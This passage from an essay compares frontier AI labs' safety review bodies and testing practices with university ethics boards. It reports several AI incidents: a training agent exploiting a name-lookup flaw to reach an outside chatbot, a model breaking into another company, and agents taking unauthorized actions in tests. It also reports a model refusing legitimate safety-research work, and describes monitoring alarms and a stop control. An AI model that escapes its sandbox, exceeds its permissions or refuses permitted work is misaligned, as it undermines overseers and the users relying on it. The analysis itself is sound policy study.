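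For a model at the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI not just to slow down but to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Instead of halting, OpenAI specified stronger controls within days and let work that met them continue. This arguably served the rule's purpose, since the halt was only meant to last until suitable controls existed. But OpenAI wrote the new standard while it had a valuable model waiting, which is a bad time to decide how much safety is enough.

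On August 18, OpenAI published a fuller account of the pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Press reports called this a rewrite. eWeek described it as "rewriting the whole thing," which is more than OpenAI had promised.

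OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. The estimate applies only to the monitored work, although eWeek presented it as a fifth of an entire computing cluster. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

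Neither August statement mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so the public can't tell whether the group recommended all these steps or leadership acted first and consulted it later. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. One of OpenAI's models broke into another company that same month. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

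On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. This response was much better than in July, when nobody was monitoring the model, but it took far longer than the 30 minutes staff were supposed to have for the most serious alarms. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. By November it had also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though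 someone must still decide to give the order.

OpenAI has published several parts of a new review system. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments, but OpenAI called this standard an aspiration for AI and was working on a framework to formalize the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the organizations' access was much more restricted than the "employee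 level" access chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not issued a new Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version therefore remained its fullest public account of who decides, although the company had treated that version as no longer sufficient in its August statements.

### How these bodies differ from IRBs

In both OpenAI's system and ethics review, someone submits evidence, and a committee judges the risk and can ask for changes. The two differ mainly in what happens when the committee objects.

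| | Institutional review board | Safety review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal regulation | Company policy, with some duties under California and EU law |
| Independence | At least one member has no other tie to the institution | Leadership appoints the advisory group; a board committee oversees |
| Power to stop work | Can refuse or suspend a study, and officials can't overrule a refusal | The group recommends, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
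| Cases | Often dozens of items at a meeting, from drug trials to questionnaires | Frontier models, major internal agents and significant changes; the framework gives no number |
| Publicity | Mostly private | Test results and reasoning for major deployments, sometimes redacted |
| Appeal | The researcher gets written reasons and can respond | No formal appeal |

OpenAI is more open about its review decisions than most IRBs. It publishes why it considered a major model safe enough to release, although it chooses what to redact. Few universities publish why a board approved a drug trial.

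IRBs also work under federal officials who can shut down a university's research. AI companies have begun to face something similar. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The order against Fable 5 was an export-control directive that cited national security, not a judgment on whether Anthropic's reviewers had done their work properly.

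OpenAI has no formal appeal, but this matters less to product teams because the group's recommendation goes to the chief executive anyway. A team that wants to release its model therefore gets a second hearing from someone with commercial reasons to agree. An employee who thinks the group was too lenient can report a possible violation of the framework, but has no right to a new decision if the group followed the rules and merely misjudged the risk. People outside the company, who would suffer most from such a mistake, have no way to request a new decision either.

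## How the scope of AI review has grown and shrunk

No study appears to have measured mission creep in the committees that review frontier AI models. Companies don't seem to publish the records needed to measure it, which would show how many cases a committee handled each year, how long each one took, and who decided to add new work. The available evidence consists of companies' written policies, a leak about Google's review of research papers, and interviews about boards that mostly oversee algorithms in health care and finance.

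Companies have often expanded and narrowed the scope of AI review. They mostly did so on purpose, so little of the growth counts as mission creep in the strict sense, though some of the changes were still mistakes.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google began asking its researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects, as Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). A longer version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists many of the subjects, including location data, religion, self-driving vehicles, China, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, and bias in Google's own services. Google already checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets, so for most papers the change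 intensified an existing review. Requiring researchers to consult before starting a project also extended review to their choice of subject.

Research on some of these subjects can hurt people, for instance by using location data that reveals where someone lives and worships. But the oil industry and insurance seem sensitive mainly because of Google's business and public image. On an internal page, Google justified the policy by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues, without separating harm to other people from embarrassment to the company.

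The edits suggest that avoiding embarrassment mattered a good deal. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks videos for YouTube's users, to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems can spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and polarize politics. The published version said they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it no longer mentioned Google's products. Another team found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the team published the finding but cut a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

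A company can reasonably have lawyers check legal claims made by people who aren't lawyers, but it is harder to see how removing YouTube's name from a paper about the dangers of recommendation systems made anyone safer. Google chose the policy deliberately, so it was not mission creep in the strict sense. It is closer to a university knowingly giving its IRB a task that protects no research subject, though the task at Google did protect the company.

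Insurance Journal describes at least three papers whose authors Google asked to soften their criticism, in a year when Google's researchers had more than 1,000 projects under way. The reporters relied on internal documents and employees, some of them unhappy, and Google declined to comment. Their account shows that the review could lead to such requests, but not how often it did. It is also unclear whether the policy affected that year's best-known dispute, over a paper by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru on the harms of language models. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

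Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, said the company was improving its paper reviews because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome." Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, worried about censorship. A quicker review would have addressed Dean's concern but not Mitchell's.

### New subjects in frameworks and model reports

Safety frameworks have expanded more openly. OpenAI (2023) wrote in its first Preparedness Framework that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new ones. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation, among other risks, to its framework. These additions are plausibly connected to severe harm, and the company announced them, so they are ordinary growth.

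If anything, AI companies' safety frameworks seem too slow to take in new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unidentified risks. While an IRB that reviews too much may waste historians' time, a safety committee may never look for a risk that is missing from its list.

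The reports that companies publish with their models have also come to cover many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks as well as self-harm, gore, eating disorders, teenagers' emotional reliance on the model, and whether the model refuses harmless requests. The report describes the work of many teams and doesn't show that the Safety Advisory Group spent any time on eating disorders, so its breadth doesn't establish the kind of sprawl that critics see in IRBs. There are also good reasons for the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves.

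Some of the pressure to cover more comes from outside, as Baldwin said it did for IRBs. The Future of Life Institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to its 2026 index, and one of its expert reviewers criticized companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities." The military indicator followed a real change at the companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military applications.

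### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the company's legal duties, overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework, but the two define severe harm differently.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own priorities | Duties under California and EU law |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
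| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for manipulation |

A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would easily meet the legal definition of severe harm but fall far short of OpenAI's own. The 2026 document also lists among the main risks subjects that OpenAI had moved down its own list in 2025, when it made nuclear weapons and some forms of autonomous behavior Research Categories, which are risks that it studies but does not test for at each release.

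This is extension, because the framework now covers more risks and smaller disasters. It may add less work than one would expect from the table. OpenAI describes the top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical level in the older framework, so one set of tests can serve both. It also repeats its earlier explanation that nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. Most of its tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory."

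The new document adds a written justification for accepting the risks of each model, and OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform it. IRBs acquired privacy reviews in much the same way, because they already saw every study. Lawmakers chose these duties openly, so this isn't mission creep either. But the duties still add work, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the group got more people or time for it.

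### Persuasion in, out and back again

OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion twice in less than three years. Its 2023 framework listed persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The risk levels ranged from a model about as persuasive as a low-quality article to one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nations and extracting secrets. The category also included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place.

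This stretched the idea of catastrophe slightly, since an election can be rigged without anyone dying. But OpenAI had explained its reasons and set out levels, and a model at the highest level would clearly be dangerous.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its five new criteria for tracking a risk, but it did not say which criteria persuasion failed.

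Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told them the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, thought the decision was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, pointed to the danger for children and people in authoritarian states.

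Monitoring after release is probably the better way to catch a propaganda campaign, because a laboratory test can't reproduce thousands of messages to real people. But monitoring can detect a campaign only once it has begun. It also reveals little about a model still in development, which is when a model able to manipulate OpenAI's own staff would first be a problem.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi made the most damaging criticism, that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category. OpenAI created that list for capabilities that fail its criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, and persuasion seems to belong there. OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category, mentioning social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under a category for models that undermine their safeguards, but it dropped the general ability to change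 people's minds.

In 2025, OpenAI had a decent argument for no longer letting a persuasion score block a release, but that argument didn't justify dropping persuasion from its framework. If a risk is hard to measure, that is a reason to study how to measure it. Such research was feasible, as the British government's AI institute has since published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

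The subject returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation," in the document on legal duties. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks in the document, but for this one it gives no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also repeats the view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The law put the subject back on the list, but the 2026 document contains less about how to measure it than the 2023 framework did.

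The scope of the European rules had nearly shrunk in the same way as OpenAI's testing. Goldman and Kahn noted that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft code of practice had made tests for disinformation voluntary. Companies and legislators were hearing the same objections to testing, and both were inclined to accept them.

### Weaker promises and lighter tests

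A company can also weaken its review without removing any risk from the list, as the Future of Life Institute found in companies' pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta backed away from its own. OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. These changes don't strictly narrow the scope of review, since reviewers may examine the same risks as before, but they affect whether the reviewers' findings can lead to a pause.

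The argument for these changes is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify. Each company can then wait for the others. OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but they still allow OpenAI's safeguards to weaken as a rival's do.

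Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining publicly and at length why it dropped the unilateral pause. xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks during the study, and some revisions made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has weakened its practice or only simplified its published framework, and that matters most when the change comes just before a big release.

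OpenAI's widely reported retreat from its 2023 release limit was smaller than it looked. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards were good enough.

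Changes to when OpenAI tests its models received less attention but may matter more. In 2023 the company promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind them more than doubled. The 2025 version of the policy makes review during development depend on the company's forecasts, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the older rule would have caught that model, but it would have required tests even of models that OpenAI did not expect to be dangerous.

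OpenAI also promised less testing of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. In 2023 it planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, but in 2025 it mentioned such tests mainly for models whose weights it would release, which anyone could then retrain. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said publicly that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," though he was happy overall to see an update.

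Scope can also shrink through interpretation. In the same week as the update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Whoever interprets the word "frontier" decides what gets reviewed, as with "research" in the Common Rule. Ambiguous wording led IRBs to review oral history, but it let OpenAI leave out a powerful new model. OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 internally, but the public had no report to check.

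### The government institutes

Governments narrowed the scope of their own institutes during the same period. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

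Narrowing the scope could be a sensible correction for a body mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. A small team of specialists has limited time, and other regulators can deal with a biased hiring algorithm. But the change helps only if those regulators do so. Renaming the British body the AI Security Institute also didn't settle what its staff would study. The institute still features its persuasion experiments prominently on its website, while OpenAI has no persuasion tier.

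Access to models may affect the scope of AI review more than a change of remit does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and describe its role as growing. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. If a company stops cooperating, the institute's scope shrinks to what is already public.

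### Interviews about algorithm review boards

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort's *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) is the closest thing to a study of company review committees. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them had a board that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

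The boards differed greatly in scope. Both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed everything, though the finance boards put more effort into riskier projects. Others read only documentation, and one looked at projects when developers asked. Five could stop a project, but the technology company's board could not. In finance, approval might be almost instant for a low-risk project and take up to a month for a complex one. At one health organization, approval could take more than a year.

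The interviews don't show whether that year was well spent. A critic of IRBs might see it as a warning, but software that works with patients' records can injure someone. The boards couldn't show whether the time was well spent either, because almost nobody could say what success would look like. Some counted reviews and approvals, and one person suggested the absence of public failures. IRBs have had the same problem for decades, and the boards had it almost from the start.

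Of the 17 people in Hadley and colleagues' study, seven named added bureaucracy as a challenge, and one board had stopped asking every developer to present in person because it took too much time. More of them worried about pressure to do less review. Thirteen described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said colleagues saw governance as losing money by slowing development. People who worked on responsible AI were often among the first to lose their jobs, because the harm they had prevented was invisible.

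These interviews are useful evidence about the pressures on a board, but they don't measure drift, because the researchers spoke to each person once and did not follow any board over time. They recruited participants mostly through their own networks and conferences. A frontier developer's safety committee also has a different job from a hospital board that checks a scheduling tool.

### Where the comparison with IRBs fails

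The interviews suggest that the biggest difference between the two systems is that delay does far more harm to an AI company than to a university, which it hurts little. One would therefore expect companies to expand review where delay does little harm and to trim it where the harm is large.

The limited record fits this pattern. Google lost little revenue when a paper on recommendation systems came out late or with its criticisms removed, but an embarrassing paper could make headlines. Its paper reviewers were in roughly the same position as an IRB, and their demands grew. By contrast, four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, which apply to their most valuable models.

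AI reviewers also lack a limit that IRBs have. The Common Rule tells IRBs to disregard long-range social effects, but these are the main subject of AI safety review. Almost any new ability might harm somebody eventually, so a cautious reviewer could always find another reason to test. OpenAI's high threshold for severe harm partly limits the scope of its review, as the exclusion does for IRBs. But when OpenAI described persuasion as a problem for society as a whole, it came close to applying the IRB rule, which makes no sense in AI safety review.

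A university's review board can add its own demands to the Common Rule, but only the government can remove a federal requirement, so demands tend to pile up over the years. An AI company can delete a risk from its framework in one revision, so it can drop unnecessary requirements more easily, but it can also drop useful ones much more easily.

Several causes of creep remain despite these differences. Committees that see every model will pick up extra duties, as the Safety Advisory Group has. Lawsuits and accidents will lead to more tests, some of them useful. Undefined terms are also still common. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. A reviewer at a nervous university can use such vague terms to justify adding a safeguard,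 while an executive at a company racing to release a model can use them to justify dropping one.

AI review also still rewards paperwork. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. That was reasonable, because outsiders can't see much else. But a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs, just as a university could satisfy federal auditors with better minutes.

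New laws could strengthen either tendency, depending on what they punish. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A fine of that size is unlikely to delay a major model, but it may well lead lawyers to draft vaguer frameworks, because a company can't easily break a promise to "consider" something "as appropriate." Universities once promised to apply federal rules to all their research and then had to deal with the consequences, which gives AI companies a reason to promise less.

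Suspension is a much stronger threat, though the order against Fable 5 did not concern the quality of Anthropic's review. If regulators suspended models because a review had missed something, companies would face the pressure that universities felt around 2000. They could also, for the first time, lose sales by approving too much.

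## How routine cases take attention from catastrophic risks

A routine case here means one that poses no catastrophic risk, such as a minor update or a small internal tool. Adding routine cases to a review body's work makes a catastrophe more likely only if they use up something the body is short of. In AI review, that means expert reviewers, time to test a model before its release date, and the hours of the people who decide. Nobody has shown this happening at an AI company or on an IRB, but good evidence shows that time is short, and some arithmetic shows how much this could matter.

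### Too few reviewers and too few days

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

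Rules against conflicts of interest further shrink the pool of experts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended, according to METR. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This demand is sensible, but disqualified experts are hard to replace in such a small field.

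Testing time is easier to document. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and testers had disclosed, using an AI model and spot checks. These are some of them:

| AI model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
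| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for at least 20 business days of testing in most cases, and none of these tests met that minimum. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with three weeks or less, testers can run existing tools and find obvious flaws, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

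In the table, testing time rose for GPT-5 and then fell, and the testers were doing different jobs, so it doesn't show a steady decline. But some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

Short gaps between releases also leave little time for longer tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a test of 20 business days would have taken four of those weeks.

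Companies could give testers more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies share their models voluntarily and testers have to keep the companies' goodwill. Longer tests require more supervision from the company and may delay the release. A US government order described in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* seeks access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, down from 90.

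Extending the testing period just before release would not help with a danger that arises earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whatever the release dates. Testers also need access to the right things, however much time they have. Apollo began a four-month pilot at OpenAI, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the work so much that it may not reach a conclusion.

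Decision-makers' time is the least documented. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a process at Anthropic in which one team tests for dangerous abilities, another criticizes its work, a responsible officer reviews the result, and then the chief executive decides. The public safety report on Opus 4.6 is 212 pages long (ypyl, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*) and would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page. A chief executive may well read only a summary, in which case the decision depends on what somebody else chose to include.

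Careful outside review can take months. In May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on AI that automates research. By then, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for three months.

The Opus 4.6 report covers a wide range of tests, but it does not clearly show that routine work crowded out work on catastrophic risks. Anthropic tested whether the model would help people produce junk science, and whether it deferred more to governments when users asked questions in the local language. One of its two tests of the model's ability to sabotage safety checks failed to bring out what the model could do, and the company had no replacement ready. But the junk science test had only 90 prompts, and the time it took might not have been enough to build a good sabotage test.

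### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose that a reviewer who spends *t* hours on a dangerous case finds the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). If the reviewer hasn't yet found the flaw, each further hour has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten hours give a 63% chance of finding it, and another ten raise that only to 86%. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the effect easy to see.

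A team with 200 hours and 10 dangerous cases can spend 20 hours on each, so it catches 86% of the flaws. If it also takes on 90 routine cases and gives every case equal time, each gets two hours, and the team catches 18%. With the same 200 hours, it now misses about eight of the ten dangerous flaws instead of one or two.

Ninety extra cases may be too high an estimate for a committee that reviews only frontier models, but smaller additions also take attention from catastrophic risks. The table shows this effect and some other variations.

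| Assumption | Hours per case | Dangerous flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous cases only | 20 | 86% |
| 10 routine cases added | 10 | 63% |
| 90 routine cases added | 2 | 18% |
| 90 added, and the team's hours double | 4 | 33% |
| 90 added, and the team's hours grow tenfold | 20 | 86% |
| 90 added, and practice makes reviewers twice as fast | 2 | 33% |

If staff grows in proportion to the caseload, the added cases cost money but don't reduce the catch rate. But a company can't quickly hire ten times as many people who understand both pathogens and AI. It can use AI for some of the work, and Anthropic already uses Claude models to grade records of other models' behavior. Anthropic checked whether the graders favored their own kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave higher marks when told that Claude had produced the behavior, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2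 points on a ten-point scale. This is encouraging, but it tests only one kind of bias. If the grader and the model under review share a blind spot, even a lot more grading may not reveal the problem.

Learning from routine cases helps less than one might expect. A reviewer who has seen ninety normal results will probably recognize a strange one sooner, but would have to work ten times as fast to make up for having two hours instead of twenty.

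The result also depends on how quickly flaws come to light. If reviewers find each flaw within two hours or never, 20 hours are no better than two, and time spent on routine cases doesn't cause them to miss any flaws. If the first five hours on any case go into setting up tests, 20 hours catch 78% of flaws and two hours catch none, so the team would do better to review a few cases properly and skip the rest. Charnock and colleagues' discussion of short tests suggests that reviewers find obvious flaws quickly but need purpose-built tests to find subtle ones. The developers have probably found many of the obvious flaws themselves, so the slower testing is likely to matter more for catastrophic risks.

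The least realistic assumption is that reviewers spend equal time on every case. They tend to hurry through cases that look harmless, which would avoid most of the loss if they could reliably tell which cases were harmless.

Added scope also does little harm when a team has hours to spare. With 10,000 hours, it could take on all 90 routine cases, spend 100 hours on each case, and still catch nearly every flaw. The same is true if the new cases go to people who would never have worked on the dangerous ones. A lawyer who checks marketing claims takes no time from a virologist, unless the virologist has to attend the same meeting.

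### Evasion and delayed research

The calculation assumes that every dangerous case reaches the reviewers. Staff who have filled in a long form for ten trivial updates may stop believing that the form has a purpose, and describe the eleventh change as too small to need review. If they fail to submit two of the ten dangerous cases, the team catches only 69% of the flaws even if it spends 20 hours on each of the other eight. More hours can't raise that above 80%. Staff could do this without being dishonest, because terms such as "significant change" leave room for a convenient reading. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens at AI companies, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

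Heavy review can also delay the research that would improve review. To study how models get around safeguards, researchers need to give models dangerous tasks, sometimes with the safeguards off, so their proposals look like the work reviewers are supposed to stop. Anthropic found a similar problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to help build a tool that would make safety tests harder for AI models to recognize, apparently because the request resembled misuse. Opus 4.6 refused in this way much less often than other recent Claude models, and researchers could often get past the refusals by rewording their requests. A committee that judges projects by topic could make the same mistake, and its refusals would be harder to get around.

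Some delays of this kind have better reasons. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some outside testing of its models' hacking abilities after AI agents took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models in September 2026, it also suspended their evaluation. Both companies had reason to pause and check their controls. But pausing tests also delays learning what the models can do, so a review body should count that delay as a drawback even when it recommends a pause.

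Outside testing can also slow internal research. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company needs staff to set up secure access and supervise the testers, and staff with the right experience may not have time. They suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would help more with negotiation than with the technical work.

### Harms that are happening now

Some harms short of a catastrophe are serious, and it would be callous to call them routine. Families allege that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. A biased hiring system can deny people jobs today, and criminals can use AI to defraud more victims than they could without it. Nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe of the kind safety frameworks describe, so critics of those frameworks can fairly ask why the best reviewers should spend their time on deaths that may never happen.

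They are right that these harms are not routine. A chatbot for teenagers may have a flaw that kills someone, and finding it takes skill, so it belongs with the dangerous cases in the calculation. Suppose the team adds ten cases of this kind to its ten catastrophic ones. Each case then gets ten hours, and the team catches 63% of both kinds. It now finds 12 or 13 flaws in total, up from eight or nine, but it misses nearly four of the catastrophic ones, up from one or two. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people each flaw would hurt and how likely it is to do so, and the two sides disagree about this.

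With a second team of the same size, the company would catch 86% of both kinds without having to make the trade. This is the best reply to the objection because it treats both sorts of harm as serious and leaves only the question of who should handle each. Reviewers' hours are not interchangeable anyway, since a psychologist who knows how suicidal people talk would add little to a review of pathogen risks, as would a virologist to a review of a companion chatbot. The AI Evaluator Forum letter similarly asks companies to bring in several outside organizations, each with expertise in its own area of risk, and to let them assess serious incidents of real-world harm as well as the models.

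Some present harms are also better handled by a team that works after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that fixed tests before release cannot, even in principle, detect emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of skills, because both build up over months of use. That goes too far, because a long simulated conversation can show that a chatbot encourages dependence. But people who watch how customers use a product will see more of these harms than a committee that meets once before launch.

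Handing routine cases to another team works only if that team exists and has the staff and authority to change the product. According to figures in *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organizations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. A safety committee that hands discrimination or self-harm cases to a two-person team with no authority has, in practice, narrowed the scope of review.

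It is hard to say whether current or catastrophic harms get too little attention now. The Future of Life Institute grades companies separately on current harms and on existential safety, which includes their plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic got a B- for the first and a D+ for the second, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. The two grades rest on different indicators, so they don't measure how much time a company spends on each. They also don't show that the leading companies neglect catastrophic harms in favor of current ones, or the reverse, since reviewers found many problems in both areas.

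A single committee would probably spend more time on present harms than on catastrophic risks. Present harms bring plaintiffs, reporters and sometimes a court date, while a catastrophe has no victims to complain until it is too late. This is a reason to reserve some hours for catastrophic risks, but not to cut the hours spent on suicide.

### Small incidents as warnings

A committee that deals only with catastrophes may also miss their warning signs. At Johns Hopkins, another volunteer had a bad reaction before Ellen Roche did, and that small incident indicated a serious danger.

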